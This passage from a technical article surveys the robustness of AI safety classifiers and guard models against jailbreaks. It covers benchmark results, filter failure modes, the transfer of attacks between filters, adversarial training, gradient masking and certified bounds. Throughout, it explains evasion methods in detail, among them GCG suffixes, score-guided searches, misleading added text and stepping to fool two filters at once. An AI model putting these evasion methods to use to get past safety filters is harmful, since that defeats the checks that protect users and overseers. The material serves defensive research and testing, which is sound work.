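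Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, correctly classified about 664 public prompts. It also correctly classified about 496 harmless prompts, counting public and new ones together. At most 10 of those 496 were new, so between 486 and 496 were public. That leaves 168 to 178 correct decisions on the 800 harmful public prompts, or 21% to 22%. The table gives estimates calculated the same way for six of the guards.

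| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
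| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three most accurate guards caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent fall of 26 points comes from the different mix of prompts. The share it catches also depends on which harmful prompts a tester chooses. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a version of Llama Guard 3 caught about 90% of the jailbreak prompts.

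Young acknowledges that the study can't prove the suspected leak of public prompts into the guards' training data. A difference in style could also explain the results, since public prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, while the new ones place it in a plausible professional setting. Testing the guards on new prompts written in the explicit style would help separate the two explanations. If the guards did well, unfamiliar style would be the likelier cause.

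The sample of new prompts is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points, and people who write prompts for such a study may favour styles they expect to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. At least one of the paper's examples of a harmful new prompt reads like an ordinary security question, so a guard that allows it has not clearly made a mistake.

Some failures occur because the guard returns no verdict. In Young's tests, Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the kind of content the guards should have blocked.

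Leong found that reasoning models used as safety monitors can also fail to return a verdict, because the hidden reasoning they write before answering counts towards the same output limit as the answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score for any of 100 inputs. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts, and 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with GCG text attached. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as "safe", the filter lets every unscored input through without reporting an error.

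Unfamiliar text can also cause false alarms. Leong's DeBERTa classifier flagged 62% of the creative-writing prompts in a collection of harmless traffic, although nobody had optimised them to trigger it.

### Local sensitivity and coverage of the data

Gradients measure only a filter's local sensitivity, which is how much its score changes when an input changes slightly. They don't measure whether the filter gives the right answer across the many kinds of text it may receive, a separate property called coverage.

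Take an input whose score is *s* and a threshold of *t*. If the gradient *g* stays about the same nearby, the distance to the decision boundary is approximately

$$\frac{|s-t|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

A harmful prompt that scores 2 above the threshold, with a gradient of length 5, is about 2/5 = 0.4 from a missed detection. But the same request in completely different words might score 3 below the threshold. The filter would already miss that version, and the gradient at the first prompt provides no information about it.

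A filter can be stable under small input changes and still be inaccurate. In an extreme case, a filter that gives every input a score of −5 has zero gradient everywhere, so no small change can alter its decision. It would pass a test of local sensitivity perfectly while missing every harmful input. A filter could also classify every prompt in a large test set correctly even though all of them lie very close to the decision boundary.

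Google researchers and their collaborators measured a similar distinction in an older study of Perspective API, *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024). They tested whether an automatic method could produce toxic comments that both fooled the classifier and contained a type of toxicity missing from the comments it started with. Replacing words with synonyms fooled the classifier less than 10% of the time. A language model that made larger edits fooled it 35% to 48% of the time, but mostly with types of toxicity already in the starting comments.

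Even the best method met both conditions only 5% of the time. Many of the generated comments contained no new type of harm, so this doesn't mean that Perspective handled 95% of new types correctly. The result mainly shows that automatic methods were poor at exploring unfamiliar kinds of harm, so finding few failures with such a method is weak evidence of good coverage.

The choice of inputs affects gradient analysis in the same way. Of the 7,671 toxic comments in the data that Lal and colleagues used, 75% were insults and only 3% were threats. An active subspace computed from these data would probably reflect mainly insults, so it could leave out a direction along which the classifier's output changes sharply only for threats.

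Improving a filter's accuracy on unoptimised prompts need not improve its resistance to optimised ones, or vice versa. The classifiers that Leong studied coped well with familiar jailbreak templates, but the DeBERTa one was sensitive to optimised text. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard made most of its errors on fluent prompts that no search had altered. Training on more kinds of harmful text might reduce errors like Qwen3Guard's without moving the decision boundary any further from existing prompts.

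### Transfer between filters

An input built against one filter often fails against another. Shi and colleagues took images altered to cause false alarms in each of four filters and tried them on the other three, where only 0.7% to 3.7% caused a false alarm. They attribute this to the filters' different vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into vectors.

Leong found limited transfer between classifiers for text. After the GCG search, the DeBERTa classifier scored 49 of the 100 prompts as safe, including two it had scored as safe beforehand. On 37 of the 49, Llama Guard 3's score differed from DeBERTa's by more than it normally would. Random text of the same length produced such a disagreement on only 6, so the gap came from the optimisation and not just from the odd text. Llama Guard 3 may have given some of the other 12 prompts a low score from the start, so the search did not necessarily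 fool it on those.

The angle between two filters' gradients helps explain these results. A step of 0.4 along (−0.6, 0.8) lowers the score of the probe with gradient (3, −4) by 2. The same step lowers the score of a probe with gradient (4, −3) by 1.92, so the attack transfers almost completely, but it doesn't change the score of a probe with gradient (4, 3). In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated gradients are usually almost perpendicular, so we would expect attacks to transfer weakly unless the filters have learned similar features.

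Models with a common origin are more likely to share such features. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) studied models trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents they read. Text optimised on one defended Llama model worked on a related one 63.9% of the time, while text optimised on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it. These defences are part of the chatbot rather than separate filters, but many guard models are also built from the same few language models.

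A second classifier from the same family as Leong's DeBERTa model disagreed with it on 46 of the 49 prompts, more often than Llama Guard 3 did. Two networks with the same design can apparently learn different directions when their training differs.

Attacks can also transfer better from one model to another than they do in reverse. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text optimised on a Llama model with stronger safety training worked better on a Qwen model than text optimised on the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. Success also depended on the prompt and the suffix. Services that use the same model for different tasks can share a weakness. In *FlipJev* (2026), changes found for one task altered an average of 18% of decisions on other tasks.

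Someone who has the weights of two filters may be able to fool both at once, even if attacks on one transfer weakly to the other. Suppose the filters' gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The direction halfway between the two downhill directions lowers each score at 1/√2, or about 71%, of its steepest rate. A step about 41% longer than one against a single filter therefore lowers both scores by the same amount as that step lowers one. When Leong ran a search against two related classifiers together, it got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

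### From a missed input to a harmful answer

For an attack to succeed, the prompt must get past the input filter, the model must comply and give a useful answer, and any output filter must let that answer through. If a filter misses 80% of a set of harmful prompts and the model gives a harmful answer to 10% of those it receives, the attack succeeds on 8% of the set. The test of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b measured only the filter's verdict, so its 80% doesn't account for the later steps.

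For Anthropic's first paper on its filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers took a random sample of prompts from human attackers and measured how many succeeded with different safeguards in place.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

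Even with no safeguards, about 84% of the prompts failed to get a sufficiently harmful answer, so counting every prompt that passes a filter would greatly overstate the danger. With the model's safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded, and the input classifier stopped about six in seven of those. Counting every blocked prompt would overstate the classifier's effect, because many of those attacks would have failed anyway.

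Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that had got past Anthropic's older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They still see a risk, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

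A search that targets only the filter may find inputs that the answering model refuses or misunderstands. An attacker can instead optimise inputs against the answering model. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that widely used guard models also failed to flag these inputs. Missed detections and harmful answers are therefore not independent, so multiplying their average rates over different sets of prompts can give the wrong probability of both happening.

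### How developers measure robustness

Anthropic mainly measures how much effort people need to break its filters. In the 2026 tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, paid testers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. The researchers divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the testers sent.

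| Filter system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

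Reporting refusals next to vulnerabilities is useful because a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything. The last system was the best by this measure, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but its rate is based on a single vulnerability. If it had been as weak as the earliest system, the testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the queries were independent. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

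The measure also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Rates per query also don't show how much the effort varied between attacks. The one serious attack on the last system took 30 hours to find, while the only attack that worked on all eight questions for the second system took 100 hours.

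For quicker comparisons, they replayed about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had already produced. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks at a threshold where it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Replaying exchanges takes little effort and is repeatable, but the testers hadn't designed those attacks to get past this probe, so new attacks could succeed more often.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues measured the share of attack prompts in fixed sets that Gemini's probes missed, while Anthropic's figure of 0.005 is the number of successful strategies per 1,000 queries. The two figures can't be converted into each other, and neither measures the distance from a prompt to the decision boundary.

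## Can a filter be made robust along these directions?

Developers can make a filter much more robust against the attacks they train it on, but attackers who know the defence still get some inputs through by designing new attacks. In one 2026 test, they got 49 of 50 harmful requests through.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For a classifier *f* with weights θ, inputs *x* and correct labels *y*, it solves

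$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where *L* is the training loss, δ is a change to the input, and ε is the greatest length allowed. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and finds the change that damages the decision most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs.

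The inner problem has no exact solution for a deep network, so programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a step along the gradient of the loss, scales the total change back if it exceeds ε, and repeats. Every step needs its own gradient, so training with *K* steps takes roughly *K* times as much computation as ordinary training. Johnson and Rim still call this training the standard for judging new defences, because it has withstood adaptive attacks that broke most alternatives.

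For a linear probe, the worst-case change can be computed exactly. If the probe's weights have length 5 and its threshold is 0, the worst change of length ε lowers a harmful input's score by 5ε. An input that scores 2 drops to 0.5 when ε is 0.3, and to −0.5, a missed detection, when ε is 0.5. Doubling all the weights would raise the score to 4 but also double the drop, so the probe would still miss the input when ε is 0.5. Training therefore has to move the boundary farther from the inputs, not just make the probe more confident.

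Text has no natural counterpart to the limit ε. Some developers perturb the embeddings, and others use gradients to choose token swaps to train on. *WARD* (2026), a guard for AI agents that browse the web, uses its own version of the two loops. An attacker generates text until it has succeeded ten times per website against the current guard, and the guard then trains on the successful text. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used paid contractors as the attackers.

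Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. Like safety filters, the models they tested give texts a score that an attacker wants to change. The table shows their results for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. In the first three columns, an attack succeeded if its edits made a worse answer outscore a better one. In the last column, an attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised a good answer's score.

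| Trained against | Random edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Random edits and all three above | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

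Training on gradient-chosen swaps made the filter more robust to those swaps and to random edits, but barely helped against swaps that a language model proposed, which need no access to the filter's weights. Training on embedding perturbations, the closest match to the formula above, helped little, probably in part because a real token swap moves an embedding much farther than the perturbations used in training.

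The combined training helped more than these success rates show, because the attacks had up to 512 steps. With it, gradient-chosen swaps needed an average of 272 steps instead of 94, counting each failed search as 512. Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed. Training against one attack can also weaken protection against another. Tamber and colleagues trained rerankers, which sort search results, on inserted sentences, and the success rate of gradient-chosen swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%.

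For toxicity classifiers, how much accuracy on ordinary text is lost by training against attacks depends on the data. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), adding attacked examples to the training data raised accuracy on attacked text from the ToxiGen dataset by 45.3 points for one classifier and 58.9 for another. On Jigsaw's data, the same approach lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6.1 and 10.9 points. Adversarial training with gradient steps failed completely on the Jigsaw data.

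### A guard trained on misleading additions

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, trained guard models against a more specific weakness. Many guards receive their instructions and the text to be judged as a single stream, so added text can lead them to judge a harmless passage instead of the harmful request, which stays in the input unchanged. These attacks got past Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard model, in 75.0% of held-out cases before training, and in 0.8% after one training run and 1.6% after another.

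The training target is the highest score that a frozen copy of the original guard, *f*<sub>0</sub>, gives to the whole text or to any of its parts:

$$\text{target}=\max\big(f_0(\text{whole}),\,f_0(\text{part}_1),\,f_0(\text{part}_2),\ldots\big)$$

If the request scores 0.99 alone, the harmless passage 0.01, and the two together 0.02, the target is 0.99.

Kanwat also trained a guard in the usual way, on labels of harmful and harmless. It resisted the attacks about as well, but it had apparently learned to ignore whatever followed the added structure. When only the text after the structure was harmful, this guard flagged 8.0% to 8.6% of the inputs, while the guard trained on the maximum flagged at least 95.5%.

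The held-out cases used formats, languages and harmless passages that were missing from the training data, so the guard hadn't merely memorised its examples. But the added text always came after the request, and the cases included only requests that the original guard flagged when nothing was added. In an ordinary test sample, the original guard flagged only 47.1% of the harmful items. Training left this share almost unchanged, as expected, because it teaches the guard to copy the original's judgement of unaltered text.

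Kanwat tried adaptive attacks, and they defeated the trained guard. The table shows how many of 50 flagged requests each search got past the guard. Boundary tokens are two reserved tokens that mark the start and end of the untrusted text and cannot appear in any user's text.

| Search | Original guard | Trained guard | Trained guard with boundary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 654 catalogued forms, plus random variations | 50 | 4 | 4 |
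| Up to 300 tries guided by the guard's score | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| The same, adding only ordinary harmless text | 35 | 26 | Not tested |

Kanwat ran GCG on 20 of these requests, and it succeeded on all 20 against the guard without boundary tokens. The score-guided search, which needed no gradients, succeeded 47 times against that guard. In 34 of those successes, it put the added text in a position that only 1.6% of the attacked training examples had used. Ordinary harmless text was enough in 26 of the 47, so about half of the remaining weakness does not depend on the trick that the training targeted.

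The same training had small side effects on Shieldstral but larger ones on a small version of Llama Guard 3. It reduced the attacks' success rate against Llama Guard from 82.0% to 2.5%, but it also increased the share of harmless texts with similar additions that the guard flagged from 2.4% to 22.5%.

### Gradient penalties and projection

A gradient penalty avoids the inner search. For a small ε, the worst loss within reach is approximately

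$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert$$

Training can therefore minimise the right-hand side, which favours classifiers with small gradients. Related methods penalise the Jacobian, the curvature, or the loss's deviation from linearity. All of these penalties describe the function near the training inputs, so they protect less against large changes to the input.

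Johnson and Rim measured the limits of this protection by penalising their digit classifier's response along the few sensitive directions computed from its weights. This took less than an eighth of the computation of 40-step adversarial training. It matched 40-step training for changes of up to 1.2% of an image's length, and three-step training for changes of up to 2%. Beyond those limits, the multi-step training did better.

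Projection is more drastic because it removes a sensitive direction altogether. Suppose a filter computes

$$s=3x_1+2|x_2|-4$$

and blocks an input if *s* is at least 0. If positive and negative values of *x*<sub>2</sub> are equally common, the gradients are (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the average outer product *C* has eigenvalues 9 and 4. A defender suppresses the top direction by replacing every input's *x*<sub>1</sub> with the average over all inputs.

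Suppose the harmful inputs are (1, ±1), which score 1, and the harmless ones are (1, ±0.2), which score −0.6. Since *x*<sub>1</sub> is always 1, replacing it with its average changes none of these scores. But the filter still has a slope of 2 along *x*<sub>2</sub>, so an attacker can bring a harmful input down to the threshold with a step of 0.5 in that direction. This is 1.8 times as far as before the replacement, when a step of about 0.28 in a different direction was enough.

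Now let the harmless inputs be (0, ±1), so only *x*<sub>1</sub> separates them from the harmful ones. The filter originally scores the harmful inputs 1 and the harmless inputs −2. After the defender replaces *x*<sub>1</sub> with its average, 0.5, both groups score −0.5. The filter then misses every harmful input, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also block every harmless one.

A compromise is to move *x*<sub>1</sub> only halfway to its average. The scores become 0.25 and −1.25, so the decisions are correct again. The slopes are 1.5 and 2, so the second direction is now steeper. But a harmful input is 0.1 from the boundary, down from 0.28 originally, because the halving reduced the input's margin by a larger factor than the overall slope. If the threshold is set midway between the groups in both cases, the distance still falls, from 0.42 to 0.3.

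Real filters can resemble either case. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* also tested switching off two attention heads. On the Jigsaw data, this worked at least as well as adversarial training, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. On ToxiGen, it was the weakest method. The paper attributes the difference to the weakness being concentrated in a few heads with Jigsaw and spread over many with ToxiGen. Removing toxicity subspaces from language models had similarly uneven effects.

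### Detectors built on internal directions

A detector can monitor sensitive directions instead of removing them. JBShield uses two directions in a chatbot's activation space. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plainly harmful prompts. The detector flags a prompt only if its activations align closely enough with both. The JBShield paper reports that no adaptive GCG attack succeeded against the detector on Llama 3 8B.

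Requiring both signals to flag a prompt reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier. Suppose each signal misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless prompts, independently of the other. Requiring both gives 1% false alarms and 19% missed attacks. Flagging a prompt when either one fires gives 19% false alarms and 1% missed attacks.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it works. In their main test, they started with 100 prompts, and the search for the strongest attack produced 88 suffixes, of which 47 (53.4%) evaded detection and drew a harmful answer. The attack pushed the first signal below its threshold and left the second active every time. The success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% when they recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples. JBShield can also edit the activations of suspicious prompts,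 and this lowered the rate in the main test to 30.7%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers, *z*. It compares them with the averages μ for ordinary prompts using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

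Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains each number's variance and describes how the numbers vary together. If one coordinate normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and as 5 in the second.

The detector computes this distance from harmless prompts and from plainly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It therefore detects unusual prompts rather than harmful ones, and relies on the chatbot to refuse the plainly harmful ones. The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks.

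When its threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the earlier attack. When the threshold was set to flag 1%, it caught 81.1% of them. Both settings flag a lot of ordinary prompts by production standards, since the Anthropic system that uses a probe refused only 0.05% of its traffic. On nine standard attacks, the new detector matched or beat JBShield on six and did worse on three. It caught 88% of ordinary GCG prompts and 58% of the prompts from an attack that writes fluent text, while JBShield caught 98% and 77%.

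Derya and Sunar also designed adaptive attacks against their own detector. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between suppressing refusal and resembling a harmless prompt.

The 7% figure warrants caution. The attack is supposed to move prompts closer to the harmless ones, but the objective printed in the paper improves as they move farther away. If this is more than a misprint, the test was weaker than intended. All the experiments also used a single chatbot, and none tested an attacker who can edit embeddings. Such attackers have beaten earlier detectors that applied the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations.

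### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can defeat gradient attacks without correcting any of the filter's errors. For example, if a developer multiplies a guard's logit difference *s* by 10, no decision at a threshold of 0.5 changes. But an input with *s* = 5 now has *s* = 50, and in 32-bit arithmetic its probability *p* of being unsafe rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of *p* contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so it becomes exactly zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. The attacker can avoid this by differentiating *s* instead.

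The mistake has been common. Johnson and Rim cite a survey of the defences presented at one conference, which found that most relied on uninformative gradients and failed once attackers accounted for this.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, studied a less obvious case. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label and gets a reward if it is right, and half the time the program replaces the guess with a random label. To find out why gradient attacks struggled against these networks, they used five indicators:

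| Indicator | What it measures | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | Mean length of the input gradient of the loss | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Input-gradient variance | How much the gradient varies when the input receives slight random noise | Higher | Lower |
| Directional input-gradient variance | The same, for the gradient's direction alone | Lower | Higher |
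| Gradient stability under attack | Cosine similarity of the gradients at successive attack steps | About 0.8 | As low as −0.2 |
| Gradient norm trajectory | Length of the gradient during the attack | About 0.6 | About 0.1 |

The gradients at unaltered images were only about 10% shorter than with ordinary training. The larger differences appeared during the attack, when successive gradients pointed in inconsistent directions. The distance an attack covers depends on how well its steps line up. The PGD attack took 250 steps of length 0.3 and was limited to moving an image by at most 7. Without that limit, the steps would cover 75 in a straight line, but only about 4.7 (0.3 × √250) if they were all perpendicular to one another.

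The next table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of two networks with the same design. The attacks did not all use the same limits, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Stronger gradient attack (part of AutoAttack) | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Search without gradients (Square Attack) | 11.6% | 12.0% |
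| Images altered to fool the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Almost all of the robustness that reinforcement learning seems to produce under PGD disappears under the other attacks in the table. Zou, Zhao and colleagues describe "gradient disruption" and conclude that the training hides adversarial regions without removing them, which fits the definition of masking.

Three checks help to tell masking from robustness:

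- **Gradient-free attacks.** An attacker with gradients has more information than one without them. If a search without gradients does better under the same limits, the gradients are misleading.
- **Transfer.** Attacks computed on the target itself should usually work better than borrowed ones. Here PGD left the network about 56% accurate, while images borrowed from the ordinary network left it 8% accurate.
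- **Larger budgets.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn any image into one from another class. Accuracy should fall to about zero as the limit grows, and if it levels off sooner, the search has failed. A length of 7 already allows an average change of about 32 units on the 0–255 scale in every colour value, so an accuracy of 56% is suspicious in itself.

Measured robustness depends on the number of search steps as well as the size of the change. Tamber and colleagues found that attacks with fewer steps made robustness look misleadingly strong.

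The checks give a different result for the guard that Kanwat trained. GCG succeeded on every request tested, so the gradients were still useful. The guard failed because its training covered too few kinds of attack.

Reinforcement learning did help when Zou, Zhao and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Under the stronger gradient attack, the combination was 36.3% accurate, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. Under the search without gradients, the figures were 32.4% and 19.6%, so masking doesn't explain all of the benefit. But reinforcement learning took about 15 times as long as ordinary training, and they tested only image networks.

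### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. Certification is an attempt to prove that no change within some limit can alter the classifier's decision. If the classifier's score can't change faster than *K* per unit of distance, and an input scores *m* above the threshold, then no change to that input shorter than *m*/*K* can alter the decision.

It is hard to find a useful *K* for a deep network. A common bound multiplies the largest stretch factors of the separate layers, and it is often far too large. For example, if one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and the next stretches the second by 10, together they stretch every vector by 10. But the bound is 100, so the certified distance is a tenth of what it could be. Johnson and Rim note that the bound is exact only when the most stretched directions of successive layers line up, which they generally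 don't.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid this problem by certifying only the last layer. They describe their work as the first formal safety analysis of classifiers that guard language models. They draw a box around the final activations of 10,000 toxic texts and ask whether the classifier would flag every point inside it. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so the lowest score in the box has an exact formula:

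$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* are the weights, *b* is a constant, and *l<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>* are the box's limits on coordinate *i*. For the probe with weights (3, −4), take a box with *x*<sub>1</sub> between 1 and 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> between −1 and 0. The lowest score is 3, so the probe flags every input in the box. If *x*<sub>2</sub> can go up to 1, the lowest score is −1 and the certificate fails.

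It failed for all three trained classifiers, whether they used one box or several smaller ones, because no box that contains a missed text can pass and some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already scored as low as 0.002. The failures therefore reveal ordinary errors and don't show that small changes to correctly flagged texts would evade detection.

The second method fits bell-shaped distributions to the same activations and calculates the share of the probability that lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for a classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for one built on BERT. Lowering the threshold raised the BERT classifier's share to 100% but reduced its accuracy on the test texts from 90% to 70.5%.

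These percentages don't guarantee the decision on any particular text, and they depend on how well the distributions fit. The Llama classifier flagged all 100 toxic test texts, but its percentage was only 80%, while the GPT-2 classifier flagged 85 of them and its percentage was 90%.

### What a bound promises about text

A bound in embedding space covers every text whose embeddings lie within the certified distance. Suppose each token's nearest neighbor is at a distance of 1. A certified distance of 0.4 then covers only the original text, so it provides no protection against an attacker who can change the text but not the embeddings directly. A certified distance of 2.5 covers replacing up to six tokens with their nearest neighbors, because by Pythagoras' theorem six changes of length 1 at different positions give a total distance of √6, or about 2.45.

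Even a large certified distance does not cover many easy changes. Adding a single word at the start shifts every later token by one position, so the embeddings at almost every position change. A paraphrase may keep the meaning and still be far from the original. If a filter misses a harmful text, a certificate can only show that it would also miss nearby versions.

Certification can also wrongly fail a filter, because the point that breaks the filter may not correspond to any text. Kezins and colleagues couldn't turn their failing points back into prompts, because a final activation compresses the whole input into one vector.

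Certificates that count tokens are easier to interpret. In *CluCERT* (2025), the certified radius is a whole number *d*, and the classifier's decision stays the same for every text that differs from the original in at most *d* tokens. The replacement tokens can be any distance from the originals in embedding space. But the definition compares texts position by position, so it doesn't cover insertions or a complete rewording.

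Derya and Sunar describe an earlier defence against added tokens called erase-and-check. It checks versions of the input with some tokens removed and blocks the input if any version looks harmful. If an attacker added five tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so a filter that would have blocked the original is certain to block the input.

This guarantee requires many checks when the added tokens can be anywhere in the input. For example, there are 658,008 ways to remove five tokens from a 40-token input. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

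A bound on a classifier that uses another model's vectors holds only while those vectors stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) says that operators typically assume the vectors will barely change when the underlying model is updated. After an update, a text's vector may fall outside the certified region, and the developer has to compute the bound again.
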